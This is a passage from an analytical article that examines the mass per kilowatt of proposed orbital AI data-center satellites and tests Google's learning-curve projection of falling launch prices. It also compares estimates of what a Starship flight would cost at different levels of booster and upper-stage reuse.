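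Forethought acknowledges that no one has flown radiators like these. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought infers from the results that a complete system could reach about 90 watts per kilogram, or 11 kg per kilowatt. That is between Harper's reference and heavy designs.

Forethought estimates that if the new radiators don't work, keeping the 1990s design would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. That is about 32 kg per kilowatt, well below the 77 kg implied by the station's performance, perhaps because Forethought assumes the old design runs warmer. At 77 kg, launching the radiators alone would cost about $19 billion per gigawatt.

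### Structure, shielding and spares

The remaining parts are each small, but together they add 5 to 18 kg per kilowatt by Harper's estimates. Harper allows 2 to 7 kg for the structure and the machinery that unfolds it, 0.5 to 2 kg each for propulsion and communications, and 2 to 7 kg for spare capacity.

Harper's reference design allows 3 kg of shielding per kilowatt, which is easier to check. Google's radiation estimate assumes protection equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter. A box 8 feet high, 3 feet wide and 4.5 feet deep, about the size of an Nvidia rack, has a surface area of 13.7 square meters. Covering it would take about 370 kg of aluminum, or 2.6 kg per kilowatt for a 142-kilowatt rack. A more compact computer would need less shielding, and the satellite's other parts would block some radiation.

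Harper's complete budget, in kilograms per kilowatt of computing, is as follows.

| Part | Light | Reference | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 5.0 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| Solar arrays and power distribution | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Batteries | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Cooling | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Structure and deployment gear | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Radiation protection | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Communications | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
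| Propulsion | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Backup capacity and spares | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Other systems | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Allowance for unknowns | 2.8 | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| Total | 21.3 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

Harper labels every row an engineering assumption. Not counting the allowance for unknowns, cooling accounts for a quarter of the difference in weight between the light and heavy designs, more than any other part.

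The light design is close to Google's 20.3 kg per kilowatt, but only because it combines a radiator that runs too hot for current chips with solar arrays at the ambitious end of developers' targets. Harper also counts only the power that reaches the computers, whereas Google counts the panels' whole output.

### How well the estimates agree

Several independent estimates fall near 40 kg per kilowatt. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 Starship launches deliver about 4 gigawatts. Forethought assumes a fully reusable Starship carries 150 tonnes per flight, which works out to 41 kg per kilowatt, almost exactly Harper's reference figure. Turyshev's range of 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt includes both figures.

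The agreement between Forethought and Harper is less reassuring than it looks, because Forethought assumes heavy solar panels and light radiators, while Harper assumes the reverse. Putting Forethought's Starlink-type panels and heavier radiators into Harper's reference design raises the total to about 55 kg. Using Forethought's lighter versions of both gives about 40 kg.

A range of 40 to 55 kg per kilowatt therefore seems reasonable for a satellite built with near-term technology. A company that builds thousands of satellites might well make them lighter, since manufacturers usually cut weight once they have a reason to. But Google's figure of 20 kg would require nearly every part to turn out light.

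### What SpaceX and Starcloud claim

SpaceX's figures are much lower than any of these. The best known is 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, or 10 kg per kilowatt. According to Converge Digest, it appears in SpaceX's application to the US Federal Communications Commission to operate orbital data centers, which was filed on 30 January 2026 (FCC, 2026). Chief executive Elon Musk repeated the figure in a memo about SpaceX's acquisition of the AI company xAI, Telecompetitor reported. Van Berkel quotes the same claim from Musk and dates it to October 2025.

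A million tonnes of satellites a year, at the claimed 100 kilowatts per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of computing. That power-to-weight ratio is a goal for a huge future constellation, and SpaceX's first design does not meet it.

That design is AI1, the first of a planned series of computing satellites called Starmind. SpaceX's *STARMIND* lists 150 kilowatts of computing at peak, 120 kilowatts on average, and 70 kilowatts per ton, which is 14.3 kg per kilowatt. It doesn't give the satellite's total mass. If SpaceX used peak power to calculate the 70 kilowatts per ton, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes, or 17.9 kg per kilowatt of average computing. If it used average power, the satellite weighs about 1.7 tonnes.

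SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, gave a more cautious figure of 200 launches per gigawatt in *Gavin Baker interviews SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen at Mission Control* (2026). He also described a Starship that carries 100 tonnes, which matches the design target for the current version in SpaceX's investor prospectus, the *S-1/A*. If every launch carries a full load, that works out to 20 kg per kilowatt. This fits AI1 fairly well. Each launch would deliver 5 megawatts, or about 42 satellites averaging 120 kilowatts, and at 2.1 tonnes each they would weigh around 90 tonnes, close to Starship's 100-tonne capacity.

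If AI1 weighs 2.1 tonnes, its solar panels and radiators could take up about 1.6 tonnes, which would leave about 0.5 tonnes for everything else. The solar panels produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026), so they must cover about 600 square meters. They would weigh 1.3 tonnes if they weigh as much per square meter as the Starlink V3 array in Forethought's model. The radiators measure up to 110 square meters, according to *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (Tom's Hardware), and would add 0.26 tonnes if they weigh as much per square meter as Forethought's lighter radiator panels.

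That leaves less than 0.6 tonnes for the computers, structure, batteries, propulsion, lasers and shielding. A comparable Nvidia rack on the ground weighs almost 1.6 tonnes. Forethought's stripped-down solar array would leave about 1.2 tonnes. The design could still work, but SpaceX would need very light panels and would also have to cut much of the rack's weight.

The radiators look more plausible. With 120 kilowatts spread over both faces of 110 square meters of radiator, each square meter of surface must emit 545 watts, which an ideal radiator does at about 48°C. Harper's 35% deduction would raise the temperature to about 85°C, uncomfortably close to the chips' limit. The Space Station's system sheds about 70 kilowatts over 422 square meters, according to figures Tom's Hardware cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

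Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk raised AI1's average power to about 160 kilowatts and its peak to about 250, with batteries supplying some of the peak. The original 150-kilowatt panels could not sustain that average, so the satellite will need more panel area and larger or hotter radiators. The figure of 70 kilowatts per ton comes from the earlier specifications.

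Starcloud's first satellite is a poor guide to large designs. It weighs 60 kg and carries one Nvidia H100, according to Forethought. Even if the chip drew its full 700 watts, that would be 86 kg per kilowatt. Small satellites carry a lot of overhead for each chip, so a bigger one should weigh less per kilowatt. The Next Web describes a planned 200-kilowatt successor but doesn't give its mass.

Starcloud plans to eventually assemble a station from computing modules of roughly 40 megawatts each. If each module had to fit on one 100-tonne Starship flight, it could weigh no more than 2.5 kg per kilowatt, less than a quarter of what Nvidia's rack weighs per kilowatt. A 200-tonne flight would allow 5 kg per kilowatt, the same as the computers in Harper's light design. These limits exclude the solar array, which would travel separately.

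Companies have flown only small computing payloads so far. Harper lists two computing nodes that Axiom Space launched in January 2026. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit, according to Forethought. AI1 exists only as a design. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin rack. *STARMIND* gives late 2027 as the earliest date for deploying SpaceX's AI satellites, while SpaceX's prospectus gives 2028.

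### From tonnes to gigawatts

The range of masses translates directly into launch bills. A 100-megawatt data center built to Harper's reference design would weigh 4,140 tonnes. At Google's $200 per kilogram, launching it would cost

4,140,000 kg × $200 = $828 million

The light design would cost $426 million to launch and the heavy one $1.55 billion. The next table also includes the figures from Google and SpaceX, and spreads each launch cost over five years, as Google does. The last column shows the power capacity of 370,000 tonnes of each satellite, the mass in Google's projection.

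| Design | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Launch bill for 100 MW at $200/kg | Launch bill per kW per year | Power from 370,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 100 kW per ton | 10 | $200 million | $400 | 37 GW |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 14.3 | $286 million | $570 | 26 GW |
| Google, from Starlink v2 mini | 20.3 | $406 million | $810 | 18 GW |
| Harper, light | 21.3 | $426 million | $850 | 17 GW |
| Harper, reference | 41.4 | $828 million | $1,660 | 9 GW |
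| Harper, heavy | 77.6 | $1.55 billion | $3,110 | 5 GW |

The yearly launch bill for the reference design is about twice the $840 that an efficient data center would pay for electricity at the average American industrial price. The bill for the heavy design exceeds the top of Google's range for electricity on Earth.

The 370,000 tonnes would therefore be enough for about 18 gigawatts of computing satellites at Google's mass per kilowatt, or about 9 gigawatts at Harper's reference figure. Either total would leave no capacity for internet satellites or other cargo.

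They also include satellites that would have stopped working before the decade ended. If SpaceX launched the mass at a steady rate and each satellite lasted five years, only 185,000 tonnes would still be in service at the end. That is about 9 gigawatts at Google's figure for mass per kilowatt, or 4.5 at Harper's. For comparison, Forethought cites forecasts that companies will build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centers on Earth by 2030.

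## How a learning curve produces 370,000 tonnes and 1,800 launches

Google gets its 370,000 tonnes from a learning curve, a formula that ties the price of a product to how much of it people have already made. Theodore Wright described the pattern in a 1936 paper on the cost of airplanes. Each time total output doubles, the cost falls by roughly the same percentage, which economists call the learning rate. For rockets, output means cumulative mass, the total launched since a chosen starting point.

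The formula is

P = P₀ × (M ÷ M₀)^log₂(1 − r)

P₀ and M₀ are the price and the cumulative mass at the start, r is the learning rate, and P is the price once the cumulative mass reaches M. With a learning rate of 20%, the exponent is log₂(0.8), or −0.322, so the price falls by 20% each time the cumulative mass doubles.

### From $1,800 to $200

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start their curve at the introduction of Falcon Heavy in 2018, with a price of about $1,800 per kilogram and about 400 tonnes launched. To reach $200, the price has to fall ninefold:

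ln(9) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8) = 9.847 doublings

400 tonnes × 2^9.847 = about 368,000 tonnes

Google rounds this to 370,000. The unrounded figure comes to 1,840 Starship flights.

| Doublings | Cumulative mass (tonnes) | Price per kg | Starship flights since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $1,800 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | $1,440 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,600 | $1,150 | 6 |
| 5 | 12,800 | $590 | 62 |
| 8 | 102,400 | $302 | 510 |
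| 9 | 204,800 | $242 | 1,022 |
| 9.85 | 368,000 | $200 | 1,840 |

Every doubling of the total mass launched cuts the price by the same percentage but requires twice as much additional mass as the doubling before. The first doubling takes two Starship flights and lowers the price by $360 per kilogram. Going from 204,800 tonnes to 368,000 takes more than 800 flights and lowers it by $42 per kilogram.

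Google's fallback case is a launch price of $300/kg. By the same arithmetic, that sixfold fall takes 8.03 doublings of cumulative launched mass, which requires 72% less mass than reaching $200/kg.

### How much the inputs matter

Rearranging the formula gives the mass required for any target price:

M = M₀ × (P₀ ÷ P)^3.1

Small differences in price produce large differences in tonnage because the exponent is 1 ÷ 0.322. Raising the starting price by 10% raises the required mass by about a third. The next table uses Google's formula to show the effect of changing one input at a time. Only the first row and the $300 row correspond to figures in Google's paper.

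| Input changed | Additional mass (tonnes) | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|
| None (Google's case) | 368,000 | 1,840 |
| Learning rate of 18% | 861,000 | 4,300 |
| Learning rate of 24% | 102,000 | 510 |
| Target price of $300 | 104,000 | 520 |
| Starting price of $2,000 | 511,000 | 2,550 |
| Starting price of $3,600 (Falcon 9) | 3,170,000 | 16,000 |
| Starting mass of 800 tonnes | 736,000 | 3,680 |
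| Payload of 100 tonnes per flight | 368,000 | 3,680 |

The learning rates of 18% and 24% are the ends of Google's own range. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the estimate depends on the source of the price data and on whether the count begins at Falcon 1, Falcon 9 or the reusable Falcon 9, but that a variety of choices all give about 18 to 24%. Because the projection covers nearly ten doublings, the number of flights required ranges from 510 at a 24% learning rate to 4,300 at 18%.

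The learning rate matters less when the curve is used to estimate price from the mass launched. If SpaceX did launch the full 368,000 tonnes, the price would be about $255 at a learning rate of 18% and $120 at 24%. So the formula gives a usable range for the price after a given mass, but a very poor estimate of the mass needed to reach a given price. The figure of 1,800 launches is based on an estimate of that needed mass.

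### Why the curve starts with Falcon Heavy

The starting price matters even more than the learning rate. If Google had started from the $3,600 per kilogram it uses for Falcon 9 elsewhere in the paper, its calculation would have required about 16,000 flights.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the price of a newly introduced rocket is "likely tied to some underlying economic reality", whereas later prices depend more on the market and competitors. They also stress that the required mass is "highly sensitive to chosen initial conditions".

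The argument has some merit because a company setting the price of a new rocket has to consider what the rocket costs to build and fly, and a company with few competitors can later keep the price the same while its costs fall. But the choice also combines the price of one rocket with the mass launched on another. Google's chart plots the lowest price SpaceX has achieved against the total mass launched on all its rockets. The latest price is Falcon Heavy's, and nearly all the mass since then has flown on Falcon 9.

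SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's investor prospectus, reports about 650 orbital launches by 31 March 2026, only 11 of them on Falcon Heavy. Even if each of those 11 had carried the maximum 64 tonnes, they would account for less than a tenth of the mass SpaceX has launched.

The 20% is also based on little history. It begins with Falcon 1, a small rocket that cost at least $30,000 per kilogram. At 20% per doubling, the price takes about 12.6 doublings to fall from there to $1,800, so the count of launched mass has to begin at around 64 kg, the mass of one small satellite. Most of those doublings happened when SpaceX had launched very little, and the price fell to its present level in large drops when SpaceX introduced Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. Google is extending a trend based on a few rocket introductions by almost ten more doublings.

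### What happened to prices after 2018

Since SpaceX has kept launching, it is possible to test the curve on the years after its starting point. SpaceX puts its total mass to orbit at about 7,400 tonnes by the end of March 2026, counting payload it actually deployed. That is 4.2 doublings from 400 tonnes. At 20% per doubling, the price should be

$1,800 × (7,400 ÷ 400)^−0.322 = about $700 per kilogram

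Falcon Heavy's advertised price is about $1,520 per kilogram at maximum payload, and Falcon 9's is about $3,170, according to *The $200/kg Threshold*. The cheapest advertised price is therefore more than twice the learning curve's figure, and the price of Falcon 9, the rocket most customers use, is 4.5 times that figure. Small customers who share a rocket pay $7,000 for each extra kilogram.

If list prices stay where they are, the gap between them and the learning curve will widen. At its current pace, SpaceX will pass 10,000 tonnes of total launched mass in 2027, when the curve gives about $640 per kilogram.

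A fall from $1,800 to $1,520 over 4.2 doublings is a learning rate of about 4%. Falcon 9's record is no better. SpaceX cites a NASA estimate of $2,700 per kilogram for the first version in 2010, which is around $3,500 in today's money. The list price per kilogram has since fallen by perhaps a tenth, even though the company has learned to land its boosters and has flown one of them 34 times.

SpaceX's costs have almost certainly fallen much further than its prices. ARK Invest's estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram, if it refers to SpaceX's own spending, is much closer to the curve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say SpaceX's near-monopoly supports its margins, and they expect competitors such as Blue Origin to reduce them. This is a reasonable explanation for why prices haven't followed the curve, but it means the curve describes SpaceX's costs, whereas Google projected a price from past prices.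 If experience lowers only SpaceX's costs, launching 370,000 tonnes doesn't guarantee customers a price of $200 per kilogram.

Another defense is that eight years without a new rocket is an unfair test, because prices fall mainly when a new one arrives. That may well be right, and if so, the next fair test of the curve will be Starship's introductory price.

### Restarting the curve today

SpaceX has launched only 2% of the 368,000 tonnes, and the rest would take about 1,800 Starship flights. But it has already completed 43% of the doublings in cumulative mass, and the price has hardly changed. The next table shows the curve restarted at 7,400 tonnes, with a 20% learning rate and several possible prices.

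| Price at 7,400 tonnes | Where the price comes from | Additional mass to reach $200 (tonnes) | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | A cheaper Starship | 120,000 | 600 |
| $700 | Google's curve | 355,000 | 1,800 |
| $1,000 | An early Starship estimate | 1.1 million | 5,500 |
| $1,520 | Falcon Heavy's list price | 4.0 million | 20,000 |
| $3,170 | Falcon 9's list price | 40 million | 198,000 |

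Restarting the learning curve from today's Falcon prices gives absurd numbers. They aren't forecasts, because Starship is a different rocket, but they show that Google's result depends entirely on Starship's arrival. Google's figure of 1,800 launches holds if customers can buy Starship flights for about $700 per kilogram when it enters service, but a starting price of $1,000 would triple the number of launches required.

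One could also argue that Starship should have its own curve, with cumulative mass counted from near zero. Early doublings would then require very little additional mass. If the price were $1,000 after the first 400 tonnes, a 20% rate would bring it to $200 after only 59,000 more tonnes, or about 300 flights. The formula doesn't determine how much of Falcon's experience carries over to a rocket with different engines, different fuel and a reusable upper stage.

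### Evidence from 4,405 launches

SpaceX's history is too short to decide between these versions. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) compiled a much longer record of 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, covering more than 330 rocket configurations. They converted every cost to 2024 dollars per kilogram to low Earth orbit and compared each year's average with the cumulative payload capacity launched up to that year.

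They found that the average fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, and that it fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. In Google's formula, this rate corresponds to an exponent of −0.34, compared with Google's −0.32. Cumulative payload explains 79% of the variation in cost over the whole period and 95% since 2000 (both measured on logarithmic scales).

The learning rate varies a great deal by period, so the 21.2% estimate is weaker independent support for Google's 20% than it looks. Terzi and Nicoli estimate 17% per doubling during the Cold War and 44% afterward. At 21.2%, the number of flights in Google's calculation would fall to about 1,190, but at 17% it would rise to about 7,100. At 44%, SpaceX's cheapest price should already have fallen to about $160 per kilogram, roughly a tenth of what it charges.

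That second result is so far off because the two studies measure different prices. Terzi and Nicoli track the average cost of all the payload capacity launched in a year, which falls whenever customers move from an expensive rocket to a cheaper one, even if neither rocket gets cheaper. Google tracks the lowest price SpaceX has achieved, which cannot fall just because customers switch rockets.

Terzi and Nicoli split their data at 1995 to separate the two effects. Before then, the whole decline came from payload moving to cheaper families of rockets, while costs within families rose. Since 1995, costs within families have also fallen with practice, but the move to cheaper rockets has contributed more. They estimate that costs within a family fall by only about 6% per doubling, or 8% per doubling since the end of the Cold War.

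Falcon Heavy's list price implies a learning rate of 4%, which is close to those figures. Since 2018, the Falcons seem to have become slightly cheaper with practice, as ordinary rockets do. The 20% rate seems to describe an industry that keeps replacing its rockets with better ones.

If launching a kilogram on Starship costs $1,000 after the first 400 tonnes, and the price then falls by 6 to 8% each time the total mass launched doubles, it would be $440 to $540 after another 370,000 tonnes. To reach $200, SpaceX would need further generations of rocket, a first version of Starship that launches for much less than $1,000 per kilogram, or a price that falls unusually fast because the whole vehicle is reusable.

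### What the long record implies for 2035

Terzi and Nicoli also forecast costs, more cautiously than Google does. In their central scenario, the average cost falls to about $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. It does not reach $200 before the forecast ends.

The forecasts use a faster rate than 21.2%, because Terzi and Nicoli found that costs began falling faster around 2010, when Falcon 9 first flew, and assume this will continue. The faster rate must be at least 40% per doubling. Their central scenario adds about 36,000 tonnes worldwide by 2030, and the world had already launched 15,517 tons by early 2022, according to figures Elon Musk gave in Payload's *Musk Gives Starship Update from Starbase*. The total mass launched would therefore double fewer than two times while the cost falls by more than half.

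At the long-run rate of 21.2%, falling from $3,868 to $200 would take 12.4 doublings. Starting from even the 2022 total, that means more than 80 million tonnes, over 200 times Google's figure of 370,000. The gap comes from the different starting points, since Google and the Cambridge-led study have nearly the same learning rate.

The forecasts of mass are a more useful check on Google's date. About 4,900 tonnes went to orbit in 2025, according to *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, the University of Cambridge's account of the study. (This figure is probably the rockets' capacity rather than their actual cargo. SpaceX made over 165 Falcon 9 flights that year, and 165 flights at 22 tonnes each would be 74% of the total, which matches SpaceX's share of about 75% in the study.) If the annual mass grew by 13.3% a year, as in the central scenario, the world would launch about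 104,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2035, which happens to be the mass Google associates with $300. At 21% a year, the study's most optimistic scenario, the total would be about 162,000 tonnes.

Growth since 2020 has been faster than either, at 31% a year. If that lasted another decade, the world would launch about 290,000 tonnes by 2035. Reaching Google's 370,000 tonnes would require growth of about 35% a year, even if every rocket in the world counted toward SpaceX's experience. SpaceX alone, which now delivers roughly 2,100 tonnes a year, would have to grow about 50% a year for ten years.

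Terzi and Nicoli checked their method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. They conclude that the method probably underestimates future price falls, since it relies on past data and the industry is speeding up. They also acknowledge that forecasting is hard during such a change.

### Slopes and steps

Averaging over hundreds of launches smooths out some abrupt changes. Costs fell steeply in the 1960s, to about $20,000 per kilogram by the early 1970s. Then the Apollo program ended, NASA retired the Saturn V, and the average cost barely changed for about two decades, even though the cumulative mass launched kept growing.

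In the early 1970s, experts expected launches to cost $400 to $600 per kilogram by the 1980s, in 2018 dollars, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), but the average stayed around $18,500 until about 2010. The partly reusable Space Shuttle, which flew during those years, cost about $61,700 per kilogram, according to a NASA history cited by *The $200/kg Threshold*. The earlier Saturn V had cost about $5,200. A new generation of rockets can raise costs, and reusable parts don't save money if refurbishing them takes a large permanent staff of technicians.

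The next large drop in launch costs came with the Falcon rockets. SpaceX calls booster reuse "another step-function drop" in the cost of reaching space. Google's paper marks the same sudden drops on its chart and acknowledges that moving to Starship would be another.

If launch costs fall in steps, a learning curve can still describe the long-run average, but it can't predict when the next drop will come or how large it will be. This limits its use in planning a constellation for 2035, which depends on one particular drop.

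It is also uncertain whether launching more mass is what lowers costs. Terzi and Nicoli found that a rule in which costs decline with time explained 74% of the variation, against 79% for cumulative mass. Cheaper launches also attract more cargo, so part of the relationship must come from price affecting mass. If time and engineering caused most of the decline, flying the same rocket 1,800 times would not produce the whole price cut. The time rule gives a decline of 2.9% a year, which would leave the average near $2,900 per kilogram in 2035.

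### The comparison with solar panels

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer doubts about a long decline by citing solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% per doubling for more than 40 years. They also mention shipbuilding and aerospace as precedents.

Solar panels cost $130 per watt in 1975 and $0.31 in 2023, according to Terzi and Nicoli, who calculate a learning rate of 20.2% between 1975 and 2019. They find that launch costs have fallen faster than solar prices for a given increase in scale. But solar prices fell further overall between 1975 and 2023, by 99.8% against 85.3% for launch, because solar output grew much more.

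But solar panels are close to ideal for this kind of learning. Factories make hundreds of millions of nearly identical panels a year, and a manufacturer can try a small change on one production line, measure the result within days and copy it everywhere. Rocket companies build far fewer rockets, and a failed experiment can destroy the vehicle and ground the fleet.

Reuse makes the difference larger. If SpaceX flew each Starship ten times, 1,800 flights would take only 180 of them, and at a hundred flights each, only 18. The more times each rocket flies, the fewer SpaceX has to build and the less it learns from building them. Engines are the closest to being mass-produced, since each booster has 33, but even 180 boosters would need only about 6,000.

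SpaceX could learn from operations instead, by finding quicker and cheaper ways to inspect, refuel and relaunch the same vehicle. That is more like running an airline than making solar panels. It may bring large savings, particularly at first, but the solar record is weak evidence of how long they would continue. Google's precedent shows that a 20% learning rate can last for decades in at least one industry, but it is disputed whether the same is true of launch.

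Another difference is that the panels need no fuel, while every Starship flight burns propellant. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that the price of propellant will eventually set a minimum launch cost, though one far below $200.

### Who pays for the early flights

Solar manufacturers also benefited from having buyers at every stage as prices fell. Satellite builders bought panels when they were very expensive, and each price cut opened a larger market. Launch providers need a similar series of customers. Prices fall only after companies have launched an enormous mass, and many potential customers are waiting for lower prices.

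*Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) shows the same dependence in a different, simplified model, which it calls a "spherical cow". The model starts at $2,000 per kilogram and combines a 20% learning rate with economies of scale, so that doubling the yearly mass cuts the cost by a further 21%. For the cost to reach $30 per kilogram in 30 years, the world would have to be launching 436,000 tonnes a year by then, about eight Starship flights a day. The paper concludes that the very low cost is feasible if the very high launch rate also happens.

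The cost in that model falls below $200 after about 16 years, when launches total roughly 24,000 tonnes a year. Because the cost depends partly on the current launch rate, a slump in demand would raise it again, whereas in Google's formula experience is permanent and the price can only fall.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues see steady demand from AI satellites as one way out. That works only if some buyers have a reason to go first despite a considerable cost disadvantage. At $700 per kilogram, the launched power price is about $2,800 per kilowatt per year for Google's Starlink-like satellite and $5,800 for the reference design in *The $200/kg Threshold*, compared with about $840 for electricity at an efficient American data center.

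At the prices along Google's curve, which fall from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram, launching the full mass would cost about $108 billion, or an average of $292 per kilogram. Launching the same mass at a flat $200 per kilogram would cost about $74 billion. Early customers would have to pay the difference of about $34 billion, spread over a decade and many customers.

That sum is not prohibitive for the companies involved. SpaceX expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of 2026 alone, according to *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026). If Starship enters service at $1,000 per kilogram, the premium rises to about $95 billion and the total cost to about $310 billion.

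The cargo would cost more than the launches. Filling every flight with AI satellites built to the reference design would take about 9 gigawatts of hardware. At up to $33 million per megawatt for spacecraft and computers together, customers would have to spend as much as $290 billion, most of it before launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram. They will spend that much only if they already have a reason other than cheap launch to put computers in orbit, such as a long wait for grid power.

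SpaceX has solved this problem before by becoming its own customer. In the first half of 2026, it launched 908 tonnes for itself and 132 tonnes for everyone else, according to The Primer Desk, citing the company's quarterly report. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only 10 of its 38 launches in the second quarter were for outside customers. Starlink pays for the rest. SpaceX's internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while its launch business lost $657 million after spending $3 billion on developing Starship.

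SpaceX could do the same with Starship. The rocket has begun deploying the larger V3 Starlinks, and SpaceX's own AI satellites are due to follow. These launches could keep adding to the company's experience while its prices are still too high for outside customers.

That would supply the mass but might not bring down the price. Starlink has already taken SpaceX through more than four doublings, and outside customers have seen little of the benefit. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a company with so little competition has a strong incentive to charge more, which would reduce the mass launched and slow the fall in costs. Governments may also keep paying for their own more expensive rockets to avoid depending on one American company. For Google, which would be buying launches from a rival in orbital computing, a competitor to SpaceX is about as important as reaching 370,000 tonnes.

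## What a Starship flight would cost at each level of reuse

A learning curve projects future prices from past ones, but it doesn't show what would make launches cheaper. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also add up what SpaceX would spend on one flight of Starship's planned fourth version.

Starship has two stages. The booster lifts the rocket through the lower atmosphere and flies back to the launch site, while the upper stage carries the cargo to orbit. If both can fly again, SpaceX can spread the cost of building them over many flights:

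cost per kilogram = (build cost ÷ number of flights + refurbishment + propellant + operations) ÷ payload

### Google's estimate

For a rocket that carries 200 tonnes, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues get the following costs to SpaceX.

| Flights per component | Refurbishment, as a share of vehicle cost | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | about $460 |
| 10 | about 1% | under $60 |
| 100 | about 1% | under $15 |
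| 100 | 15% | $38 |

Propellant costs about $8 per kilogram of payload, or $1.6 million a flight, and reuse can't reduce it. That figure assumes $200 a tonne for liquid oxygen and at most $700 a tonne for liquid methane. The $700 is the price of rocket kerosene, which the paper uses as an upper limit because methane is cheaper for the same energy.

The payload, dimensions, number of engines and reuse targets come from SpaceX's plans for the rocket. The failure rate and the 1% for refurbishment come from Falcon 9, and the authors acknowledge the pitfalls of using one rocket's record to predict another's.

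For Falcon 9's booster, 1% is believable. Refurbishing one costs roughly $250,000, according to *spacex files for the largest ipo* in the investor newsletter longyield, which would be 1% of a $25 million booster. But SpaceX throws away Falcon 9's upper stage, so Falcon provides no data on the cost of refurbishing a stage that has returned from orbit. Starship's upper stage has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on its underside, according to Forethought, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem".

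The 15% case is meant to test this risk, but it may be too mild. The paper doesn't give a build cost, but its other figures imply one. At $460 per kilogram, a flight without reuse costs $92 million, and subtracting the cost of propellant leaves about $90 million for the vehicle. Refurbishment at 15% of that would cost $13.5 million a flight, bringing the total at 100 flights to about $80 per kilogram instead of the paper's $38. The lower figure makes sense if the 15% applies to only about a third of the vehicle's cost, perhaps the upper stage alone.

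Failures also affect the cost estimate more when each vehicle is supposed to last longer. If 1% of flights destroyed the vehicle, a Starship built for 100 flights would make 63 on average. At 5%, it would make only 20, while a Starship built for ten flights would still average eight.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought made a similar calculation in May 2026. It assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage.

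| Booster flights | Upper-stage flights | Build cost per flight | Operations, refurbishment and propellant | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | 150 | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | 150 | $32 |
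| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | 150 | $19 |

Take the row in which both stages fly ten times. The booster costs $60 million ÷ 10, or $6 million a flight, and the upper stage costs $30 million ÷ 10, or $3 million. Adding $5 million for operations gives $14 million:

$14,000,000 ÷ 150,000 kg = $93 per kilogram

Reusing both stages costs a quarter of the cargo, because of the fuel and equipment they need for landing.

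Without reuse, the two estimates almost agree, at $460 and $475 per kilogram. At ten flights, Forethought's $93 is more than 50% higher than Google's $60. Most of this gap comes from the payload. If Forethought's $14 million flight carried Google's 200 tonnes, the cost would be $70 per kilogram. The build cost explains hardly any of the gap, since Google's figures also imply a build cost of about $90 million.

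The rest of the difference comes from operations. Google's estimate leaves at most $3 million a flight for all costs other than the vehicle, including propellant, compared with $5 million in Forethought's. Their minimum costs also differ because Google's $8 per kilogram covers only propellant, while Forethought's includes $0.9 million a flight for propellant and $1.1 million for ground operations, or about $13 per kilogram at 150 tonnes.

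Both estimates assume more cargo than the current Starship's 100-tonne design target. At that payload, Forethought's $14 million flight would cost $140 per kilogram.

Neither includes the cost of developing the rocket. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). Spread over Google's 370,000 tonnes, that is about $40 per kilogram, two-thirds of Google's cost at ten flights. SpaceX could ignore this past spending when setting prices, but its investors presumably hope to recover it.

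### Why the upper stage matters so much

Reusing the booster saves the most money, cutting the cost of a flight from $95 million to $41 million. The upper stage accounts for $30 million of that remaining cost, so further savings have to come mainly from reusing it too. On Forethought's assumptions, launching with a new upper stage each time would cost about $194 per kilogram even if the booster lasted forever, so SpaceX could not sell launches at $200 per kilogram with a reasonable profit.

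The first few reuses of the upper stage save the most. If each booster flies ten times and Forethought's other assumptions hold, the cost falls from $228 per kilogram when each upper stage flies once to $173 with two flights, $113 with five and $93 with ten. Five flights achieve 85% of the saving from ten.

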